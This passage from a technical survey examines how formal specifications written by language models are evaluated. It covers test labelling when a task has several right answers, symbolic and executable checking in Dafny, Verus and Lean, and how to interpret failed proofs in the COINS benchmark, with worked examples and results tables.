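COINS labels a mutant's output as wrong whenever it differs from the original program's. This can mislabel a correct output when the task has more than one right answer. For the pairing problem, Codeforces gives an example answer for the numbers 1 to 8: 2 with 7, 4 with 1, 3 with 8, and 6 with 5. A program that pairs each odd number with the next even number is also correct. If that program were the original and a mutant printed the Codeforces answer, COINS would label that answer as wrong.

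A correct specification accepts both answers, so it would fail the test. An overly restrictive specification that allows only the original program's answer would pass, and the positive tests would not catch it because they contain only the original's outputs.

How often this matters depends on the tasks. In Verus-SpecGym, 489 of the 581 problems have exactly one correct output for every input. The rule could mislabel correct outputs in the other 92 (16%). In *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 210 Python methods, manual checks found only two mutants, both of the same method, that failed tests despite producing equally correct results.

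Huang and colleagues ask a language model to propose plausible wrong outputs. They justify labeling these outputs wrong on the grounds that their programs are deterministic, so a program can't produce any other output for the same input. That is enough for describing what an existing program does, which is their purpose, but not for judging a specification of a task, because a deterministic program may always return the same one of several right answers.

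*Mutation Testing with Hyperproperties* (2019) describes the same problem for models that allow several outputs for one input. Some mutants differ from the original model, but every implementation of them is also correct under the original. Labeling an output reliably therefore requires knowing every output the task allows.

One solution is to list all the right answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026) uses Dafny tests that assert that the output equals one of the listed answers. If Dafny can prove this from the specification, the specification allows no other output and the suite needs no negative tests. Listing is practical for tasks with a few right answers, but in the pairing problem, the numbers 1 to 8 alone allow 18 different pairings, which a program can print in 6,912 ways.

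A checker like the one on Codeforces can handle such tasks because it tests whether an answer is correct instead of comparing it with a stored one. VERINA's negatives are also safe as long as its reference specifications are right, because Ye and colleagues made sure the reference rejects each one.

### Where the labels come from

All of these labels depend on something or someone that people already trust. VERINA uses a reference program and specification, and COINS uses a reference program. If that program has a bug, its wrong outputs become positive tests, and the correct outputs of a mutant that happens to fix the bug become negative tests.

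Verus-SpecGym needs no formal reference, largely because other people have already written validators and checkers for its Codeforces problems. A checker does much the same job as a postcondition, since it decides which outputs are correct for a given input.

For a new request, the labels have to come from the person making it, or from someone who understands what that person wants. Yang and colleagues point out that their method can use positive and negative examples supplied by a user, without a reference program. Supplying examples is still easier than writing a reference specification. Someone who cannot read Lean can confirm that removing the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5], and a mistake in one label affects only one test.

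If a language model supplies the labels instead, it may misread the request. In the Alloy study, 14 of GPT-5's tests across three runs disagreed with the hidden reference, and 13 of them were negative tests. Nine came from one requirement, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". The reference counts professors as colleagues only if they teach a course together, but GPT-5 counted every other professor as a colleague, as many students had. If the model also wrote the specification with the same misreading, the specification would pass the model's tests.

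## Checking a logical specification on concrete inputs and outputs

A labelled test is useful only if there is a way to check whether the generated specification accepts it. A specification is a logical formula, and a computer cannot directly run every formula, even when the test fixes both the input and the output.

### Why some formulas cannot run

Consider the task of computing the integer square root of *n*, the largest whole number whose square is at most *n*. If all variables stand for whole numbers from zero upwards, a natural postcondition for the result *r* is

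r·r ≤ n ∧ ∀m. (m·m ≤ n ⇒ m ≤ r).

The second half rules out any larger answer. For *n* = 10 the correct result is 3, and the first half is easy to check, since 3·3 ≤ 10. To check the second half by brute force, a program would have to try *m* = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. For the wrong result 2, the same program would stop at *m* = 3, because 3·3 ≤ 10 but 3 > 2.

When "for all" covers infinitely many values, running the formula can show that it is false but never that it is true. For "there exists" over such a range, one example shows that the formula is true, but no number of failed attempts shows that it is false.

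Values of *m* above 10 don't matter, because their squares are also above 10. Writing "∀m ≤ n" instead of "∀m" therefore leaves the meaning unchanged and reduces the work to eleven checks. But both versions are correct, and a language model may write either one.

### Symbolic testing

Verifiers such as Dafny use SMT solvers, which can reason about infinitely many values at once without executing a formula. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses this ability to test specifications that contain quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists").

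The method replaces the body of the program with the test. The new body sets the input *x* to the test's input *i* and the output *y* to the test's output *o*, and Dafny tries to prove that the postcondition Q then holds:

{true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)}

The proof should succeed for a correct output. Lahiri also makes up to five small changes to each correct output, and the proof should fail for these wrong outputs.

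One of the tasks is to find the elements that two arrays share. GPT-4's specification, which human reviewers had labelled "strong", requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids repeats. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], Dafny proves that the specification accepts the correct output [4, 5] and fails to prove that it accepts [6]. But Dafny also proves that it accepts the incomplete outputs [4] and [5], because the specification doesn't require the result to include *every* shared element.

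Lahiri's tool could check 64 of 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. Some disagreements exposed human mistakes. At least two other "strong" specifications were too permissive, and three tests contained copying errors, such as 25 for the cube of 5.

Many of the other 89 specifications failed only because the tool could not parse them, but some revealed a limit of the method. Although SMT solvers are good at general arguments, they can be bad at calculation. To show that 97 is prime, the solver has to consider every divisor up to 96. If a specification counts the elements of an array with a recursive function, the solver has to unfold the function once per element, and Dafny limits how often it does so.

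This matters most for wrong outputs, where Lahiri treats a failed proof as a rejection. The paper acknowledges that a proof can fail for other reasons but argues that this is unlikely here, because Dafny has already proved that the specification accepts the correct output, and the two proofs differ in only one value.

However, that one value can make a large difference. Suppose the task is to find the smallest prime factor of a number, but the specification accepts any prime factor. For 194, which is 2 × 97, the solver can easily prove that the specification accepts the correct output 2. The specification also accepts the wrong output 97, but the solver may fail to prove that 97 is prime. The method would then count 97 as rejected and give the faulty specification credit for it.

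### Two proof attempts and four scores

*Spec-Harness* fixes this by attempting two proofs for every test, one that the specification accepts it and one that the specification rejects it. Only successful proofs count, so if neither attempt succeeds within 300 seconds, the test is undecided and does not affect the score. A score can therefore depend on very few tests if the verifier leaves most undecided.

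The framework reports four scores instead of one.

| Score | Share of decided tests | Repair if the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | Correct outputs that the specification accepts | Loosen the postcondition |
| PostComp | Wrong outputs that it rejects | Tighten the postcondition |
| PreCorr | Valid inputs that it accepts | Loosen the precondition |
| PreComp | Invalid inputs that it rejects | Tighten the precondition |

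The letter-swapping specification from the previous section shows why the separation helps, because its precondition is too strict and its postcondition is too loose. FormalBench, an older benchmark, gives a single score, the share of slightly altered programs that fail to verify against the specification. The faulty specification scores 0.36. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two faults but raises the score only to 0.39, so a developer or an AI agent could hardly tell from the score that the change was right.

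*Spec-Harness* applied the four scores to 14,934 specifications that the verifier OpenJML had already accepted. Six language models and two older tools had written them for short Java methods. Of these specifications, 65.2% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, but only 40.1% rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones, and 35.6% did both. About a quarter scored zero on all four because they had no postcondition or came with altered code. In 1,888 cases, the specification was just the original method with no annotations.

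These figures provide little evidence about current models, since the six include GPT-4o and CodeLlama. They show how misleading a ranking by verification rate can be. Houdini, a tool from 2001, had the highest rate, passing verification on 94% of the tasks in one benchmark and 67% in the other. It starts from a large set of candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests. Such a specification also rejects most invalid inputs, so it can score well on PreComp even though its PreCorr is zero.

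The scores also help agents write better specifications. In one experiment, coding agents could check their drafts against one set of tests, and *Spec-Harness* graded the results on a separate set they never saw. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, reached three-quarters on both postcondition scores for 75% of the tasks in the first benchmark, compared with 60% when it had only the verifier. On a sample of the second benchmark, its rate rose from 25% to 41%. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 52% to 62% on the first benchmark and from 23% to 28% on the sample, although the second gain was not statistically significant. Fewer of its specifications passed verification, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove within the limit of ten tool calls.

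The scores are only a rough substitute for human judgement. Two doctoral students rated 100 specifications, and the three-quarters rule for postconditions matched their overall verdict on 67. Most of the mismatches involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, so all four scores are worth checking.

### Compiling the formula into a program

Agarwal and colleagues also begin with two proof attempts, this time in Verus. When both fail, their evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the test. The translation uses a Verus feature called exec_spec, which turns quantifiers into loops. For the bounded version of the square root formula, the second half becomes roughly this, written here in Python:

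```
def no_larger_answer(n, r):
    for m in range(0, n + 1):
        if m * m <= n and m > r:
            return False
    return True
```

For *n* = 10 and *r* = 3, the loop runs eleven times and returns True. For *r* = 2, it returns False at *m* = 3. The unbounded version can't be translated this way, because the loop would never end.

The original exec_spec could handle only one quantified variable at a time and a few simple types. Agarwal and colleagues extended it to several variables and to sets, multisets and maps, which specifications of competition problems often need. Every quantified variable must still have a lower and an upper bound, and must be a character or a fixed-size integer, such as a 64-bit one.

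The original feature can also generate a proof that the Rust code matches the formula, but that proof sometimes fails even when the code is correct. The evaluator therefore runs the code without this proof, so each verdict depends on the translation being correct. This seems reasonable for testing, where the alternative is often no verdict.

Running the code can also fail. Numbers in a formula can be arbitrarily large, but a 64-bit product can overflow, which stops the program with an error. Loops can also take too long. For example, a specification can define a sorted array as one where each element is no larger than *every* later one, or as one where each element is no larger than the *next* one. The two definitions are equivalent, but for a sorted array of 200,000 elements, the first takes about 20 billion comparisons to check and the second about 200,000.

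### Results on Verus-SpecGym

In each of the 581 tasks, the agent gets a problem statement and a file with empty functions for the precondition and postcondition. It can check its draft against three positive tests but sees no negative ones. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. A specification has to pass all the hidden tests, which include the Codeforces hacks.

| Model | Passed all tests | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
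|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 24.3% | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 29.7% | 28.8% |

The last two columns are averages over the tasks. They confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex trails Gemini mainly because its specifications are too permissive.

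The three open models with the lowest scores often failed because their specifications did not compile. Compilation errors also account for 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failures. The scores therefore partly measure whether a model can write valid Verus and use only formulas that exec_spec can translate. Having to use translatable formulas does not seem to make the tasks impossible, because on at least 86% of them some model wrote a translatable specification that passed every test.

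The failures also don't usually mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 tasks with a single correct output for each input on which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model solved 153 of them (82%) when asked for a Python program instead.

Its results on individual tasks also varied a lot between attempts. It passed between 55.9% and 57.8% of the tasks in each of three runs, but it passed 75.6% in at least one run and only 34.8% in all three. A developer with good tests could therefore gain a lot by generating several specifications and keeping one that passes.

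Agarwal and colleagues show how much running the code contributed in a chart, without exact counts. For the postconditions written by Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex, running the code settled a large fraction of the tests, more than proof alone did. Without exec_spec, most of those tests would have had no verdict. Proof did better on preconditions, many of which are simple range checks.

### What decide and plausible do in Lean

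Lean offers two other ways to check a formula. The first is a command called `decide`, which relies on a *decision procedure*, a small program that computes whether a formula is true or false and proves its answer. Lean can assemble such procedures automatically from the ones it has for comparing numbers, for "and" and "or", and for quantifiers over a finite range.

With *n* = 10 and *r* = 3, `decide` proves the bounded square root formula by trying all eleven values of *m*. With *r* = 2, it reports that the formula is false, and running it on the negation proves that the specification rejects this output. For the unbounded formula, Lean finds no decision procedure, so `decide` can neither prove nor refute it, even for *r* = 2, where a single value of *m* would be enough to refute it.

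A decision procedure may also exist but be too slow. Because `decide` evaluates it inside Lean's logic, large inputs can exceed Lean's limits, and some recursive functions do not evaluate at all. The variant `native_decide` compiles the procedure first and is much faster, but its users must trust the compiler as well as Lean's kernel.

The second command, plausible, uses *property-based testing*, which automatically generates many inputs to find one that breaks a stated property. It can handle the unbounded formula. With *r* = 2, it tries random values of *m* and will probably find 3, which shows that the formula is false. With *r* = 3, it finds no counterexample. This does not prove the formula, and Lean marks the statement as unproven.

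Random testing can easily miss a counterexample. If *n* is 1,000,000 and *r* is 999, the only counterexample is *m* = 1000, which `plausible` is unlikely to try.

Statements with "there exists" are harder for plausible to check, because sampling can never show that no example exists. Feng and colleagues solve this for many common cases. Their extension searches the formula's inequalities for an upper bound, has Lean prove that the bound is valid, and then tries every value up to it. This works for "some position below the array's length holds a negative number" but not for "some *k* has *k*·*k* = *n*", which contains no inequality to use.

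### Finding faulty benchmark specifications by testing

Feng and Sergey (2026), who co-wrote that work, applied these tools to published benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a post on the blog *Proofs and Intuitions*. They had first tried symbolic testing, but SMT solvers can settle fewer of the resulting proofs in Lean than in Dafny. A budget that covered dozens of small symbolic tests in Dafny covered three or four in Lean.

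Their method makes three checks for each positive test:

1. The precondition accepts the input.
2. The postcondition accepts the intended output.
3. The postcondition rejects every other output.

The first two involve only fixed values. The third is a "for all" statement over infinitely many outputs, so `plausible` searches for a counterexample, which is a second output that the postcondition accepts. Purely random outputs are rarely counterexamples, so the method also tries small changes to the intended output, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list.

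One of the faulty specifications is for a VERINA task to find the last position of a number in a sorted array, or return −1 if the number is absent. When the search is for 0 in an empty array, the only correct answer is −1, but the postcondition also accepts 0. It looks up the element at position 0, which does not exist, so Lean returns the default integer, 0, which matches the number being searched for. The postcondition also accepts −2, because it places no condition on results below −1.

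A CLEVER task shows why small changes to a correct output test a specification better than random outputs do. The program must write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so the character "/", whose code is one lower, also counts as the digit 0. For the input 0, the specification therefore accepts "db/db". A random string would almost never start and end with "db", but changing one character of the correct answer quickly reveals the fault.

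The method flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA (7%) and 18 of 104 in CLEVER (17%), for a combined 31 of 292 (about 11%). Because the two rates differ so much, the combined figure depends on how many entries came from each. Feng and Sergey describe all 31 as underspecified, but Feng and colleagues classify two of the CLEVER cases differently, one as a bug in the reference program and the other as a possibly incorrect specification. Excluding those two lowers the share of underspecified entries to just under 10%.

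The checks raised few false alarms. The CLEVER team acknowledged all 18 problems, and the VERINA team fixed nearly all of theirs. The third check would wrongly flag a correct specification that allows several answers, but most tasks in these benchmarks have only one correct answer.

But the method misses many faults, as the later audit of CLEVER showed. Feng and colleagues saw the same weakness when testing specifications from their own generator. Testing caught two of the seven errors that a language model reviewer had missed, but it did not catch three specifications with needless restrictions in edge cases that no test case covered.

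The main advantage of testing is speed. Testing VERINA took nine minutes, while proving equivalence with newly generated specifications took about eight hours. The proofs helped to find only three further problems, so it makes sense to run the tests first.

### What each outcome means

The methods differ in which formulas they can handle and in how much a verdict, or the lack of one, reveals about the specification.

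| Method | Formulas it handles | Positive result | Negative result | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbolic proof attempt (Lahiri) | Any that the verifier can express, though calculation and recursion are difficult | Proof succeeds: the specification accepts the test | Proof fails: the specification rejects the test, or the solver was too weak | Not reported separately |
| Two symbolic proof attempts (*Spec-Harness*, and the first step in Verus-SpecGym) | The same | Proof that the specification accepts the test | Proof that it rejects the test | Neither proof succeeds: nothing follows |
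| exec_spec | Quantifiers with explicit bounds over fixed-size integers or characters | Code returns true: accepts, if the translation is correct | Code returns false: rejects, if the translation is correct | Overflow or timeout: nothing follows |
| decide | Formulas with a decision procedure that Lean can evaluate | Proof that the formula is true | The formula is false | No procedure, or evaluation fails: nothing follows |
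| plausible | "For all" over values it can generate, and "there exists" only with a provable bound (in the extended version) | Never proves a "for all" over infinitely many values | Counterexample: the formula is false | No counterexample: weak evidence that the formula is true |

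## What successful and failed proofs show about a specification

Yang and colleagues' COINS asks a language model to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts the tests, instead of running the specification on them. Proving works for any formula that Rocq can express, including those with unbounded quantifiers, but a failed proof attempt is hard to interpret.

### Two failures with different causes

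One HumanEval task is to return the longest string in a list, or the first one if several tie. In its specification, Claude 4.5 Opus encoded "the first" as a requirement that no position of the result come after any position of a longest string. In the list ["a", "a"], the correct result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires that 1 ≤ 0. It therefore rejects the correct output, and no prover could prove that this output satisfies it.

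The second failure is on sort_third, the task of sorting only the elements at positions divisible by three. In one test the list is already in the right order, so the output equals the input. The specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and Rocq's library has a lemma that every list is a rearrangement of itself. The model instead tried to construct the rearrangement element by element, and got an error when it applied a lemma about lists to the equation 2 = 2.

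The first specification is wrong and the second statement is true, but the proof attempts for both ended with an error message and no proof.

### What follows from each outcome

Yang and colleagues model the prover as a random process. Let S(i, o) mean that specification S accepts the test with input *i* and output *o*. Then

Pr(proof found) = p if S(i, o) is true,

Pr(proof found) = 0 if S(i, o) is false.

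The probability p of proving a true statement depends on the prover, the specification S and the test. The probability of proving a false statement is zero because Rocq checks every proof and rejects invalid ones. A successful proof therefore establishes that S accepts the test. A failure has probability 1 − p if the statement is true and 1 if it is false, so we can't tell these cases apart without knowing something about p.

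The guarantee for successful proofs holds only if the proof doesn't rely on unjustified assumptions and the specification and test are still the original ones. Rocq allows users to assume a statement without proving it, either as an axiom or with the command "Admitted". The *Logic in Coq* chapter of the textbook *Software Foundations* warns that a bad axiom can make every statement provable, including 2 + 2 = 5. In *Planning to Hammer* (2026), GPT-5.2 left parts of a difficult proof as "Admitted". COINS asks for proofs that end in "Qed", which Rocq accepts only when the proof is finished, but a finished proof can still rely on an earlier lemma that the model merely assumed. The command "Print Assumptions" lists such dependencies. COINS also has the model return a complete file for each new test, including the specification, so the model could change the specification or the test.

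*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) found that models sometimes write "meaningless stuttering proofs", but an inefficient proof, unlike an inefficient program, does little or no harm.

The asymmetry also applies to tools that use SMT solvers. Dafny's documentation gives the example that setting the last bit of a 32-bit number to zero never makes the number larger. Dafny can prove this when the statement is entirely about bit patterns, but not when it converts the result back to an integer, although both versions are true. A proof that works today can also fail after a small edit, because the solver makes arbitrary choices during its search, and even the names of definitions can influence them.

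### How much a failure says

Yang and colleagues write that a failed proof provides "no definitive information". It can still be strong evidence if p is high. Suppose the probability that the specification accepts the test was q before the attempt. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives

q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + 1 − q).

Starting from q = 50%:

| Prover's success rate on true statements (p) | Probability that the statement is true after a failure |
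|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

The stronger the prover, the more a failed proof suggests that the statement is false, ranging from almost no evidence with a weak prover to nearly a refutation with a very strong one. Interpreting a failure therefore requires an estimate of p, the probability that the prover proves a true statement, and this estimate has to come from statements already known to be true.

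### The evaluation duality

Evaluating specifications with a prover is circular, because we need a good prover to recognise correct specifications, but can only measure how good it is on specifications already known to be correct. Yang and colleagues call this the *evaluation duality*.

They avoid this circularity by starting with their own human-written specifications, which they reviewed carefully but do not claim are certainly correct. They had six language models try to prove that these specifications accept the positive tests. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, so they used it as the prover for specifications written by all six models.

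The results for GPT-5 show how much the score depends on the choice of prover. GPT-5 wrote 110 specifications that compiled. When GPT-5 was also the prover, it proved that 12 of them accept every positive test. Gemini proved this for 25 of the same 110, which raised the score from 7.32% to 15.24% of the 164 tasks.

However, Claude 4.5 Opus did better than Gemini on the specifications Claude had written. Claude proved that 83 of them accept the first test, while Gemini proved this for only 74. Rocq checked the proofs, so at least nine of the statements Gemini failed to prove were true.

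### COINS step by step

The sort_third specification has three requirements: a rearrangement of the input, order at the positions divisible by three, and no change elsewhere. For the input [9, 5, 7, 4], positions 0 and 3 hold 9 and 4, so the correct output is [4, 5, 7, 9]. COINS evaluates such a specification in four stages:

1. **Compile.** Rocq checks that the specification is well formed.
2. **Prove the first positive test.** COINS substitutes the input and output into the specification, and the prover must prove all three requirements for these two lists.
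3. **Prove all positive tests.** The prover receives the file with the first proof and adapts it to each of the other tests. The specification passes only if every proof succeeds.
4. **Try the negative tests.** The prover now attempts to show that the specification accepts a wrong output. If it succeeds on any of the ten negative tests, the specification is too permissive and fails.

In the last stage, a wrong output might be the unsorted list [9, 5, 7, 4]. Proving that the specification accepts it would require proving 9 ≤ 4, which is impossible. But if the specification lacked the rearrangement requirement, it would accept [1, 5, 7, 2], and a competent prover should be able to prove this.

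A failed proof counts against the specification in the second and third stages but in its favour in the fourth. A weak prover therefore makes good specifications look bad on positive tests and permissive ones look good on negative tests.

### Results for the models of late 2025

The models wrote one specification for each of the 164 HumanEval tasks, based on a description and the Python code. Gemini was the prover throughout.

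| Author of the specifications | Compiled | First test proved | All positive tests proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 60.98% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 12.20% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 15.24% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 4.27% | 1.22% |

The final scores, after the negative tests, are the same as those in the last column. The newest of these models date from late 2025, and provers have improved since. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, for example, models produced verified Lean translations of 97% of 1,276 Rocq statements. The comparison was also uneven, because Gemini ran with a high reasoning setting and both Claude models ran without reasoning.

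The three best models wrote 156 specifications that did not compile and so never reached the prover. In 70 of these, the model had confused types, for example by mixing Rocq's natural numbers with its integers. Another 34 lacked an import, and 26 contained a recursive definition that Rocq did not accept. One of these 26 defined a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The definition makes mathematical sense, but Rocq could not determine from its form that the recursion ends.

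Because successful proofs are reliable, the last column gives a minimum for the share of specifications that accept every positive test, and the "Compiled" column gives a maximum. For Gemini, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. Gemini therefore ranks above the three weakest models, since at most 19.51% of their specifications could have passed, but it may not rank above GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Opus, whose ranges reach 67% and 60%.

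Yang and colleagues argue that COINS distinguishes between models better than CLEVER. Its scores are more spread out, but the ranking of the top three models depends on the assumption that each model's specifications are roughly equally easy for Gemini to prove things about, and Gemini's own may well be easier. To test for such a bias, Yang and colleagues had the other models act as provers for their own specifications, and those models' scores did not rise. This shows little about Gemini's specifications, because no other model tried to prove things about them.

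### Right specifications usually fail too

The scores for human-written specifications are the best check on interpreting these results. With the same prover, only 50 of the 164 (30.49%) passed. Unless most of the human-written specifications are wrong, a correct specification usually fails COINS.

This changes how to interpret the drop between the first test and the full suite. Gemini's specifications fell from 60.98% to 28.05%, which Yang and colleagues take as confirmation that a single test is not enough, because it lets through specifications that pass by accident. But human-written specifications fell even more steeply, from 75.61% to 30.49%. Of those that passed the first test, 40% passed the rest, compared with 46% of Gemini's. The limits of the prover could therefore explain the whole drop. Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues cite the same drop as evidence that harder proofs succeed less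 often. Both effects may be real, but we cannot distinguish them using these figures.

The human results also give a rough value of p for the whole suite. If about 30% of correct specifications pass, failing the suite lowers the probability that a specification accepts every positive test only from 50% to 41%. This assumes that the human-written specifications are correct and that the models' specifications are about as hard for the prover.

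Of the 128 Gemini specifications that compiled, 46 (36%) passed, a slightly higher rate than for the human ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini's specifications are better, because the tasks for which it could write valid Rocq may be easier, and it may write definitions that it can also reason about.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes of failure. They started with each model proving tests for its own specifications, then changed either the specifications or the prover. Using human-written specifications raised the share of specifications that passed all positive tests by an average of 5.01 percentage points. Keeping the models' specifications but using Gemini as the prover raised it by 3.05 points.

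Both changes matter, but their effects are hard to compare. The average gain from changing the prover includes Gemini, for which the prover stayed the same. The other five models gained 3.66 points on average. Only 41% of the models' specifications compiled, while the human-written ones presumably all did, so part of the 5.01-point gain from using human-written specifications comes from removing syntax and type errors rather than from better meaning.

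### Why 756 proofs are not 756 independent chances

Requiring a proof for every test seems extremely demanding. If a right specification had a 99% chance of passing each test and the attempts were independent, it would pass all 756 tests, the average number per task, with probability

0.99^756 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 0.05%. To reach the 30.49% observed for human-written specifications, the prover would need a success rate of 99.84% on each test. But its rate on the first test was only 75.61%.

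The attempts are not independent. The prover adapts the first proof to each later test, so a proof that works once will often work again with different numbers. The tests of one task also share the same definitions. For example, the right lemma about rearrangements can help in every sort_third test, so a model that does not find it may fail most of them.

Repeated attempts at the same statement are also related. In *Planning to Hammer*, GPT-5.2 wrote eight separate proofs of one Rocq theorem, and Rocq rejected them all. Seven made the same error of treating "<=" as a comparison of natural numbers, although in that project it compared positive integers, which are a different type in Rocq. The model had the right overall plan, but carrying it out takes about ten additional lemmas and 176 lines.

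The theorem is provable, although eight attempts in a row failed. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, eight straight failures would have a probability of 0.4%, and it would be natural to conclude that the theorem was false. A different prover or different feedback is therefore likely to reveal more than further attempts of the same kind.

COINS requires a proof for every test, so adding a correctly labelled test can make a correct specification fail, because the prover may fail to find a proof. This cannot happen in ordinary testing. A larger suite therefore exposes more faulty specifications but also fails more correct ones. Reporting unproved tests as undecided, as *Spec-Harness* does, would avoid these false failures.

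### A negative stage that removed nothing

The negative stage removed none of the 107 specifications that had passed all positive tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that these specifications are usually precise, but the stage may instead have been too weak to catch permissive ones.

There is a good argument for the first explanation. Gemini had already written hundreds of successful proofs about these specifications. If a specification also accepted a wrong output, proving that should often have been about as hard as proving the positive tests.

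But the prover's instructions were different in this stage. They did not include an earlier proof to adapt, and they required the model to judge first whether it could prove the statement and, if not, to reply only that the specification does not accept the test. Given an obviously wrong output, the model might reply this way because the output doesn't match what the program should do, even though the specification allows it. COINS would then count this mistaken reply as a rejection.

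Yang and colleagues' discussion of weaker models does not fit the results either. They suggest that these models often failed on string tasks because their specifications were too permissive to pass the negative tests. But no specification failed at that stage, so the failures must have happened earlier, when the specifications did not compile or the prover could not prove a positive test.

One way to decide between the two explanations would be to introduce errors into some correct specifications, for example by deleting the rearrangement requirement from sort_third, and count how many of the altered specifications the negative stage removes. Another would be to require a proof that the specification rejects each wrong output, as *Spec-Harness* does.

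### Why executable definitions are easier to prove

Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how the specification expresses its requirements. Software Foundations illustrates this with two definitions of even numbers. Under the first, *n* is even if it is twice some number *k*, so to prove that 1000 is even, the prover must supply 500 as *k*. The second is a recursive function that returns true or false, so Rocq can prove that 1000 is even in a single step by running the function and getting "true".

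The difference is larger for negative statements. With the function, Rocq computes that 1001 is not even. With the first definition, the prover has to assume that some *k* gives 1001 and derive a contradiction.

Rocq allows this because its logic treats expressions as interchangeable if they compute to the same result. *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines* (Melquiond, 2026) gives the example that a proof of 2 = 2 is also a proof of 1 + 1 = 2. But a proof of x = x is not a proof that 0 + x = x + 0, because the unknown x stops the calculation. Computation is therefore most useful on concrete tests, where the input and output are known.

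A prover can even use computation to prove properties of a definition that is not executable. It first proves that the property holds whenever a certain function returns true. Each concrete case then only requires running the function. Mathematicians used this technique in the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem to reduce the analysis of hundreds of cases to a calculation.

Some properties are still easier to state without a function. For example, a definition of when a text matches a search pattern can be short and clear, while a function that decides whether a text matches amounts to a matching algorithm. Rocq also requires every recursive function to terminate in a way it can recognise, which caused some of the compilation errors above.

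COINS favours specifications with executable parts, because banning recursive functions makes the proofs harder. Two specifications with the same meaning can therefore receive different scores if one is easier to calculate with. The three stronger models used recursive functions in 31% to 44% of their specifications, about as often as the human authors, while the weaker models rarely used them.

### Recurring causes of failed proofs

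Yang and colleagues found three recurring causes of failed proofs when the specification was known to be right or had at least passed the first test.

A proof can fail because the model's proof steps don't match the goals that remain. A specification with three requirements normally leads to three goals, and the model writes a short proof for each. In a palindrome task with an empty string as input, Rocq solved the first two goals automatically, then applied the model's proof of the first goal to the third, where it made no sense.

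Better feedback should help when the overall idea is plausible but a local step is wrong, as in this case. *RAIN* (2026), a system that writes Rocq proofs, was designed for such cases. During repairs, it shows the model Rocq's internal state because the standard error messages leave out the remaining goals.

A proof can also fail because the model doesn't know the library well, as with sort_third. The models often unfold definitions such as "is a rearrangement of" and try to prove everything from scratch. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a related problem in Isabelle, another proof assistant. It analysed 7.77 million proof steps from failed attempts at 241 theorems. Isabelle rejected 69.8% of the steps, and nearly two-thirds of the rejected steps cited a fact that did not exist in that context.

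The third cause is large inputs. Rocq's basic natural numbers represent 3 as "the successor of the successor of the successor of zero", so a large number takes an enormous amount of memory. Melquiond notes that Rocq can verify that the factorial of 15 equals 15 times the factorial of 14, but cannot write out the result, which is over a trillion. Some positive tests in COINS contain much larger numbers than the first test, and their proofs crash or run out of time. A more efficient number type and a faster evaluation command, `vm_compute`, can prevent many of these failures, but the model has to use them.

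Some failed proofs were never finished. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), the best of six models proved 12% of the theorems with one attempt at each. A Qwen model proved none, and 98 of its responses were cut off before the end.

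## Proving first, then testing when the proof is inconclusive

VERINA's evaluator first uses a language model to try to prove that a generated specification agrees with the reference. If the model cannot prove this, the evaluator checks the same claim on the task's labelled tests, because a failed proof is weak evidence against a specification unless the prover is strong. When Ye and colleagues designed the evaluator in 2025, provers rarely succeeded, so nearly all of its verdicts came from the tests. Provers have since become much stronger, which changes what proofs and tests each contribute.

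### Four claims about each specification

The evaluator has to determine whether the generated precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ are each sound and complete relative to the reference versions, P and Q. This gives four claims, each of which must hold for every input *x* and output *y*.

| Claim | Formula | What it comes to on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| P′ is sound | P(x) ⇒ P′(x) | P′ accepts every valid input |
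| P′ is complete | P′(x) ⇒ P(x) | P′ rejects every invalid input |
| Q′ is sound | P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) ⇒ Q(x, y) | Q′ rejects every wrong output |
| Q′ is complete | P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ⇒ Q′(x, y) | Q′ accepts every correct output |

The last column follows from the labels. They determine whether P and Q are true for each test, so only the generated formula is left to evaluate.

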